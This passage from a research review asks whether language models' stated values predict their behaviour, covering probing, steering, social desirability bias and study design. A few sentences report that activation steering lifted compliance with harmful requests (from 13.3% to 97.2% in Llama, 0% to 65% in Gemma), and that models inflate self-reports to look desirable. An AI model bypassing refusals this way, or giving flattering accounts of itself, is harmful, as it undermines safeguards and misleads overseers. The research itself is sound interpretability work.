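The size of a projection is also a poor guide, because models use very different scales. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B, so a projection of 5 would be enormous in Llama but negligible in Gemma.

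Moral information can also be easy to decode but have little influence on a model's judgments. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tested whether 14 models represent which of five standards, such as morality, a pair of items concerns. A classifier reading selected parts of the network identified the standard 83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It did equally well on randomly chosen parts, so the information was widely spread. But the information affected the models' judgments of good and bad by only a few per cent.

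### Steering values and personas

Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, collected models' answers to about 26,000 real user queries. They found directions for Schwartz's ten values by comparing the activations for answers that expressed each value with those for answers that didn't. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering along these directions worked best in the middle layers. Steering raised the model's questionnaire ratings of the steered value by an average of 1.86 points on a six-point scale. When the model answered the same items in its own words, the value's score rose by 1.03 on a scale from 0 to 10.

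Steering moved the ratings by 37% of their range and the free answers by about 10%. The comparison favours the ratings, because Han and colleagues chose a layer and steering strength that worked well on the questionnaire. The directions also affected behaviour in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games. Steering towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering towards benevolence reduced both.

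How researchers find a direction affects what it represents. Han and colleagues found a second set of directions from answers the model gave after being told to prioritise a value. The difference between the two sets was similar for all ten values and seemed to reflect obedience to instructions. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along this difference raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from 13.3% to 97.2%. A value direction obtained by prompting may therefore partly measure how readily the model follows prompts.

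In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity, on abstract descriptions, then tested them on other kinds of text. In all six models, the probes also identified the right value in stories and in the reasoning behind decisions. A story might show curiosity through children deciphering a hidden diary, for example, without using the word. Steering along the probe directions changed which of two actions the models chose.

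Steering didn't change the models' judgments of whether an abstract passage was about a value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors. But the models were already nearly certain about most of these passages, whereas the researchers had removed the clearest cases from the other tests. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely move when the log-odds change, so steering could have shifted the log-odds as much here as in the other tests without a visible effect.

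The same problem affects *persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it follows an instruction to show a trait and when it follows an instruction not to. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) computed these vectors for 53 traits in two open models. An AI judge scored each trait from 0 to 100, first without steering and then with steering at doses of up to 2.5.

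Steering barely changed the traits that the models already showed. For nine traits relevant to agents, including being ethical and resourceful, the largest dose raised the average score by 3.8 points in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b. For 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, many of them rare without steering, the average gain was 21.4 points. But a trait that starts at 90 can gain only 10 points, so the small gains don't show that the vectors for ethical or resourceful behaviour have little influence. Negative doses would be a fairer test because they would measure how hard it is to suppress a trait the model already has.

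### Predicting which task a model will choose

The most thorough study of preferences inside a model is *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026). Two models repeatedly chose which of two tasks to complete, with the tasks drawn from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, ordinary requests and harmful requests. The researchers fitted a preference score to each task and trained a probe to predict the scores from the activations at the end of the task's text.

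| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with preference scores for new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| The same, for topics left out of training | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Ranked the relevant task first of 50 after one sentence of a character's biography changed | 36 of 40 | 26 of 28 |
| Steering along the probe's direction | Chance of choosing the steered task rose from 1% to 99% | No comparable effect |

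To steer Gemma, Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from those for the other's, using up to 6% of the activations' usual length. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The probe was more accurate in Qwen, yet steering along its direction didn't control Qwen's choices. Gilg and colleagues note that steering a single layer may work differently in Qwen's architecture, so the direction may still matter there. Even within Gemma, steering worked best at layer 23, but the probe generalised best at layer 32.

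The probe could have learned which topics a model likes without detecting the model's evaluation of them. To check this, Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character and showed it the same harmful and harmless tasks. The probe, which had scored the harmless tasks higher, now scored the harmful ones higher. A probe trained on a separate model that only encodes text did not switch. In Qwen, the gap between the scores narrowed but didn't reverse.

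In Gemma, the direction affected more than choices between tasks. Steering along it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. In another test, the researchers steered against it on one passage of a harmless business request. The model then raised ethical concerns 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they steered on a neutral passage and 0% without steering.

These results show that a model can represent how much it favours a task and use that representation when it acts. They are weaker evidence about stated values, because the probe was trained on the model's choices rather than on what it said it valued. The probe's score is also relevant to the intensity claim, not the moderation claim.

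Models don't always act on an evaluation that researchers can decode. In *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026), three models moved through a small grid towards a goal, seeing only the neighbouring cells. Here, "value" means how much a move helps the model reach the goal, not a moral value. In 34% to 58% of situations, a probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. In less than 2%, the model chose the best move but the probe did not identify it.

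The probe's success shows that the information was available, but not that the model had ranked the moves, because the probe may have done some of the calculation itself. Steering along the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects. Luo and colleagues then estimated how activations normally change when one move becomes better than another, and steered along that direction instead. This influenced choices more consistently, especially in later layers, and Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on 30 of 100 maps, up from 14. Some of the gain may come from a rule that replaced impossible moves with the possible move the probe scored highest.

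### When probabilities move and answers don't

Steering may change a model's probabilities without changing its answer. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), Huang and Liu studied this by asking Qwen3-4B for a whole number from 1 to 30, a question to which any number in the range is a correct answer. The model often favours 17. For 18 wordings of the question, they raised the activation of one neuron in layer 29 just before the model answered.

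The log-odds of 17 over 15 fell for every wording, by an average of 0.28, but the answer changed for only one. For that wording, the two numbers had been almost tied:

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 17 | 0.596 | 0.492 |
| Probability of 15 | 0.404 | 0.507 |
| Log-odds of 17 over 15 | 0.39 | −0.03 |

The next closest wording had a gap of 3.03 between the two numbers, too large for a shift of this size to reverse. With another wording, tested later, the edit reduced the odds of 17 over 15 at the second digit from about 56,000 to 1 to about 39,000 to 1, and the model still answered 17.

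Predicting the probabilities well also didn't guarantee predicting the answer correctly. Huang and Liu used the typical response to the other 17 wordings to predict the new probabilities for the wording where the answer switched. This removed 89% of the prediction error but still incorrectly gave 17 as the answer.

The effect of the change also depended on which number 17 was compared with. With the same wording, the change raised the log-odds of 17 over 23 by 0.40 but lowered the log-odds of 17 over 15. Similarly, a steering experiment could make a model favour honesty more over tradition but less over kindness, so testing honesty against only one other value could be misleading.

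As in the persuasion experiments, counting only changed answers can mislead, so researchers who steer a model also need to report the change in log-odds and the starting gap.

The study also shows that an internal change can outlast the intervention. Both 17 and 15 begin with "1", and the researchers had stopped editing the neuron before the model processed that digit. The edit affected the second digit through the model's *cache*, the intermediate results it stores for earlier tokens. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) used the cache to test states related to feeling good or bad. It compared models' choices after steering with their choices when they reprocessed exactly the same text without steering, and found that the difference in the cache affected what they chose.

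### Does internal strength predict which values a model enacts?

No published study appears to have ranked a model's values by internal strength and then tested, on separate tasks, which ones the model acts on. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) has the closest design, since it reads and steers the margin by which a model puts one value ahead of another. But it examines behaviour under explicit priorities, not whether a model acts on the values it represents most strongly by default.

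Two other studies compare moral concerns inside models. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tried to use models' activations to predict how people classify moral situations. In the best model, Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe explained at most 26% of the variation overall and 34% for care and harm, the easiest concern to decode. These results show which human distinctions the model represents, not which concerns it favours. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) removed the directions for six moral concerns from OLMo-2 7B, one at a time. Each removal disrupted text about that concern more than text about the others, but the researchers didn't compare this with removing random directions.

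Any such ranking requires distinct directions, but many overlap. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), projections onto directions for moral goodness and correct grammar correlated at up to 0.75 in Qwen2.5 7B, mostly because the grammar direction also responded to morality. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) found a single direction that represents both goodness and truth. Gilg and colleagues' preference direction also separated true statements from false ones. A large projection onto an "honesty" direction might therefore reflect general approval.

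Language models may represent certainty as a separate direction. *The Value Axis* identified a confidence pattern in Qwen3-8B, and the model corrected itself less when researchers strengthened this pattern and backtracked more when they weakened it. If a similar direction exists for moral choices, it could be used to measure how firmly a model holds a value, separately from how much it favours that value.

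Another possible measure is the steering dose needed to reverse a choice, but this depends on both the model's initial preference and the influence of the steering direction. Suppose a model favours honesty with log-odds of 3, and each unit of steering against honesty reduces them by 0.5. Reversing the choice takes a dose of 6. If the model favours tradition with log-odds of only 1, but each unit of steering against tradition reduces them by 0.1, reversing the choice takes a dose of 10. Tradition looks firmer even though the model prefers it less, because the direction the researcher found for it has less influence. A test of the moderation claim that used this dose would therefore need values with similar starting log-odds and directions of similar influence.

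## Why a consistent answer may not be a strong attitude

A model could repeat a value, defend it against objections and keep it through further training even if the value had little influence on its behaviour. Most of the measures in the preceding sections test for some kind of consistency, so they could rate such a value as strong.

Psychologists judge a test by its *reliability*, which is how closely repeated measurements agree, and its *validity*, which is whether the scores mean what researchers take them to mean. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes validity as a single argument that needs several kinds of evidence, including how respondents arrive at their answers and whether the scores relate to other variables as the theory predicts. Researchers who measure attitude strength by answer stability are using the reliability of a model's answers as the strength score, so showing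 that the answers are stable can't show that the measure is valid.

### Learned scripts and desirable answers

A model may repeat an answer because it has learned what a good assistant says. Psychologists call the tendency to give answers that others would approve of *social desirability bias*. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested models for it with a 100-item personality questionnaire, given in batches of different sizes. When GPT-4 was given 20 questions at once instead of one, its scores on all five traits moved towards the desirable end, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Paraphrasing and reordering the questions made little difference. GPT-4 could usually tell from five questions that they came from a personality test, and telling it so outright had about the same effect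 as showing it five questions. Its answers were highly consistent with one another, so the bias could not be detected from internal consistency.

The newest models in that study, such as Claude 3 and Llama 3, date from 2024, but later models can shift their answers in the same way. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, play 50 characters with known personalities. The models rated 60 statements twice, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make a good impression. Trying to make a good impression shifted the scores significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the models instead chose the more accurate statement in each of 30 pairs, made from the same statements and matched for desirability, only four combinations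 still shifted significantly. Scores from the pairs matched the characters' assigned personalities somewhat less accurately, perhaps because there were half as many answers.

If models follow a script, their answers should become less consistent when they can't easily tell what a question measures. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight open models by rewriting questionnaire items to hide the trait or value. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The trait an item measured explained 49% of the variation in a model's ratings with the original personality items and 24% with the rewritten ones, compared with about 9% for random groupings. The drop for values was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and could be due to chance.

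A socially desirable answer may still be true, however. A person who exaggerates her honesty usually hides a less flattering view of herself, but a model may have no such hidden view. The training that taught it to endorse honesty may also have taught it to be honest, in which case its stated value would predict its behaviour well.

Song, Choi and colleagues provide some evidence against this reply. They measured the probability each model assigned to ready-made responses to real users' questions, where each response expressed a known value. Instruction training changed both these probabilities and the questionnaire scores, but it didn't change the same values in both. The average similarity between the two sets of changes was −0.10, where 1 would mean an identical pattern. People's questionnaire scores did predict which of the responses they identified with, so the responses were not simply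 a bad test. But the comparison covers only four pairs of models, and the probability of a ready-made response is only a proxy for what a model would write.

Desirability doesn't explain every mismatch either. The 2025 review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports that models avoid claiming less desirable values such as hedonism when asked directly, but reveal them when prompted indirectly. However, in Song and Choi's study, hedonism ranked lower in the response probabilities than in the questionnaire for all eight models.

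Psychologists often reduce social desirability bias by asking people to judge invented cases, which disguises the purpose of the study. This method may not work for models. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026), people and eleven models acted as landlords and rated how likely they were to invite applicants to a viewing. On a five-point scale, people rated transgender women 0.21 points lower than men who are not transgender, while the instruction-trained version of Mistral 7B rated them 0.15 points higher. But the same model leaned towards stereotypes when it answered ambiguous questions about gender identity, with a bias score of 15.5, where 0 means no preference.

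Weeber and colleagues suggest that words such as "trans" trigger approving answers that models learned in later training. They didn't train models themselves to test this, and one of their results doesn't fit this explanation. The version of Mistral 7B without instruction training favoured transgender women by 0.17 points, about as much as the version with it.

### Habits of format

A stable answer can also come from a fixed reaction to a question's layout. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. When the researchers reworded the items, most models kept their answers about as often as people did. But when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on sexism, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% of its answers on racism. Researchers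 who varied only the wording would have judged most of these answers stable.

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) measured how much format affected models' scores of patients' symptoms, using many combinations of prompt and answer format. Differences between models accounted for 30.0% of the variation in scores, and differences in how the models reacted to each format accounted for another 15.8%. Differences between patients accounted for only 10.5%. If a researcher had used a single format, each model's reaction to it would have looked like a lasting trait of that model.

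A fairly good remedy for this problem is to vary the format and count only the agreement that remains across formats. This doesn't help with scripts, because a model can recognise an honesty question in any layout.

### Answers at the ceiling

If training pushes every answer to the top of the scale, stated values can't predict differences in behaviour. Suppose stated values and behaviour correlate at 0.6 when ratings vary widely. If training shrinks the spread of the ratings to 30% of the original and changes nothing else, the correlation falls to 0.22, even though each point on the scale still predicts the same difference in behaviour.

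In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), 37.3% of models' ratings of their own confidence were 10 out of 10, and the ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones better on tasks where they varied more. Only 6.0% of effort ratings were at the corresponding extreme, and these stayed informative even where they varied little. The ceiling on confidence ratings may therefore depend on the question, and a different question can sometimes avoid such a ceiling. For values, researchers could use log-odds or pairs matched for desirability. If these measures also showed no variation, the model would most likely hold the values about equally.

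### Measures that disagree, and attitudes without a holder

If certainty, resistance and spontaneous mention all reflected a single strength, they should correlate. The evidence so far suggests that they often don't, since certainty was a poor guide to which answers models kept after someone argued against them. But measures of strength correlate weakly in people too, and some still predict behaviour. Weak correlations would be a bigger problem if none of the measures predicted anything.

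Another objection is that nobody holds the attitude. *From Prompts to Constructs* points out that a model can endorse "I worry about the future", but anxiety in people presupposes a persistent self, and researchers have not established that models have one. Jung and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether to treat a model as one individual or as a population. When Song, Choi and colleagues told models to adopt a persona, such as someone over 80 or someone on the political left, the models' questionnaire answers generally shifted in the directions found in surveys of real people, but the probabilities of their responses to users did not follow those patterns.

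Researchers can answer this objection by specifying that a strength score applies to a model with a particular set of instructions. A company that deploys an AI travel agent runs one such combination and needs to know how it behaves. The score could be useful even if the model would score differently under another persona. But the company would need to retest whenever it changed the instructions, so the score would be much less convenient than one that applied to the model as a whole.

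### When erratic behaviour hides a link

Random error in either measurement weakens the observed correlation between them. If R_S is the reliability of the stated values and R_B is the reliability of the behaviour, then

r_observed = r_true × √(R_S × R_B)

Suppose the true correlation between a model's stated values and its behaviour is 0.6, the statements have a reliability of 0.9, and the behaviour has a reliability of only 0.3. The observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.27, or about 0.31. A researcher might conclude that the statements have little to do with behaviour, when the observed correlation is low mainly because the behaviour varies so much from one test to the next.

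The remedy is to observe more behaviour. If one task has reliability R, the average of k similar tasks has a reliability of

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Twenty tasks would raise the reliability from 0.3 to 0.90 and the observed correlation from 0.31 to 0.54. The tasks need to differ because running one scenario twenty times only shows how consistently a model handles that scenario, and the model might favour honesty in one scenario and kindness in the next.

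Unreliable behaviour can explain some weak results but not all of them. In the sycophancy task that Kocielnik and colleagues used, behaviour was unstable largely because the questionnaire had changed it, which is not random error. When Contreras corrected his correlations for unreliability in both measures, the one for verbosity rose from 0.40 to 0.71, but the one for caution went from −0.14 to −0.18. The correction enlarges the observed correlation, so it can't turn one that is near zero or in the wrong direction into a strong positive one. The verbosity figure is also uncertain, because confirming an observed correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models, twice as many as he tested.

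### Prediction without a human-like attitude

The main reply to all these objections is that a measure can be useful without capturing a human-like attitude. Okada and colleagues take this position. They treat questionnaire scores as tendencies to respond in certain ways to standard prompts, and make no claim about inner dispositions. On this view, it doesn't matter whether stability comes from a script, as long as more stable statements predict behaviour better.

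In a parallel case from ordinary tasks, Mehta (2026, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*) ran agents built on four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching for facts. Answers were right 82–87% of the time when an agent used at most two different sequences of actions across the ten runs, but only 41–65% of the time when it used four or more. Consistency also identified failures better than asking the models how confident they were, which did little better than guessing. The two measures were only weakly related, so one can be useful even when it disagrees with another.

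Consistency was a much worse guide to accuracy on the 36 hardest questions. Agents were consistent in 61 cases, and 52 of those were marked wrong. About 30% of the 52 were scoring errors, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul", which leaves about 36 that were actually wrong. Some of this is expected, because Mehta defined hard questions as those the models mostly got wrong. With more lenient scoring, consistent cases were more accurate than inconsistent ones in all four models, even on hard questions.

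The parallel supports using consistency as a warning signal, but there is no correct answer to check a stated value against. A model that always endorses honesty and always flatters its users is consistent in both its words and its actions, even though the two conflict. Researchers will also find mismatches that don't exist if they misread which value an action expresses.

If stability reflected a real property like human attitude strength, researchers would have some reason to expect it to predict behavior for new values and new tasks. Without that theory, their only evidence is that the prediction held before, so they have to check it on values they didn't use to find it.

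### A study that would test the claim

A decisive study would measure many values in one model and estimate b3, the coefficient on the interaction between stated value and firmness. The list that Huang, Durmus and colleagues drew from Claude's conversations has more than enough values, although many overlap.

For each value, the researchers would collect four kinds of data in separate conversations:

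- **Stated value:** 20 ratings on a long scale, with different wordings and both directions of the scale.
- **Answer stability and certainty:** another 20 ratings, used to calculate how much the answers vary and, where possible, their token probabilities.
- **Resistance and spontaneous mention:** 20 counter-arguments, and 20 tasks in which the value is relevant but the prompt doesn't name it.
- **Behaviour:** 20 further tasks that leave the model free to act for or against the value.

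A program should score the behaviour wherever it can, for instance by recording which trip an agent books. AI judges are risky because they may have learned the same stock answers as the model they are rating. In Contreras's study, models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings.

Collecting 20 ratings also guards against a false positive. Random error in the stated value flattens the observed slope, which equals the true slope times the reliability of the ratings. Suppose the true slope is 0.5 for every value, but single ratings have a reliability of 0.9 for stably stated values and 0.5 for the rest. The observed slopes would be 0.45 and 0.25, so stability would seem to moderate the link when the ratings only differ in how noisy they are. Averaging 20 ratings brings the slopes to about 0.50 and 0.48.

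The number of values depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that, in standard deviations, the slope of behaviour on stated value averages 0.4, rises to 0.6 for values one standard deviation firmer than average and falls to 0.2 for values one standard deviation less firm. Then b1 is 0.4 and b3 is 0.2. If stated value and firmness are unrelated, the interaction has a partial correlation r with behaviour, where

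r² = b3² R_S R_C R_B / (1 − b1² R_S R_B)

R_C is the reliability of the firmness measure. A standard deviation calculated from 20 ratings has an error of about 16%. If the true spreads of different values typically differ by 25%, R_C is 0.25² / (0.25² + 0.16²), or about 0.7. With R_S at 0.95 and R_B at 0.90, r is about 0.17. For an 80% chance of detecting the interaction at the usual 5% level, while controlling for stated value, firmness and extremity, the number of values is roughly

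N = (2.8 / artanh r)² + 6

| Behaviour tasks per value | Reliability of behaviour | Values needed if b3 = 0.2 | Values needed if b3 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 940 | 3,760 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 390 | 1,550 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 290 | 1,140 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 270 | 1,070 |

Testing each value with more than 20 tasks helps little. Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many values, so a study of 290 values could detect an effect about as large as that of certainty in people but would probably miss one as small as that of accessibility.

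Testing four measures of firmness requires a stricter threshold, which raises the number of values needed from 290 to about 400. The researchers would then fix their prediction and test it on about 230 new values. These should come from different families, because finding the same result for honesty and truthfulness would hardly count as a replication. The study would need 630 values and at most 63,000 conversations per model. This is feasible, since Contreras collected about 258,000 questionnaire responses. Testing more models would not substitute for testing more values, because models tend to enact very similar values.

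If b3 is positive again for the new values, firmness helps predict when a model will act on what it says, whether or not anyone calls it an attitude. If b1 is clearly positive but b3 is near zero, a model's statements help predict its behaviour, but their firmness adds little. If both are near zero even though the behaviour is reliable, erratic behaviour can no longer explain the weak link between statements and behaviour.
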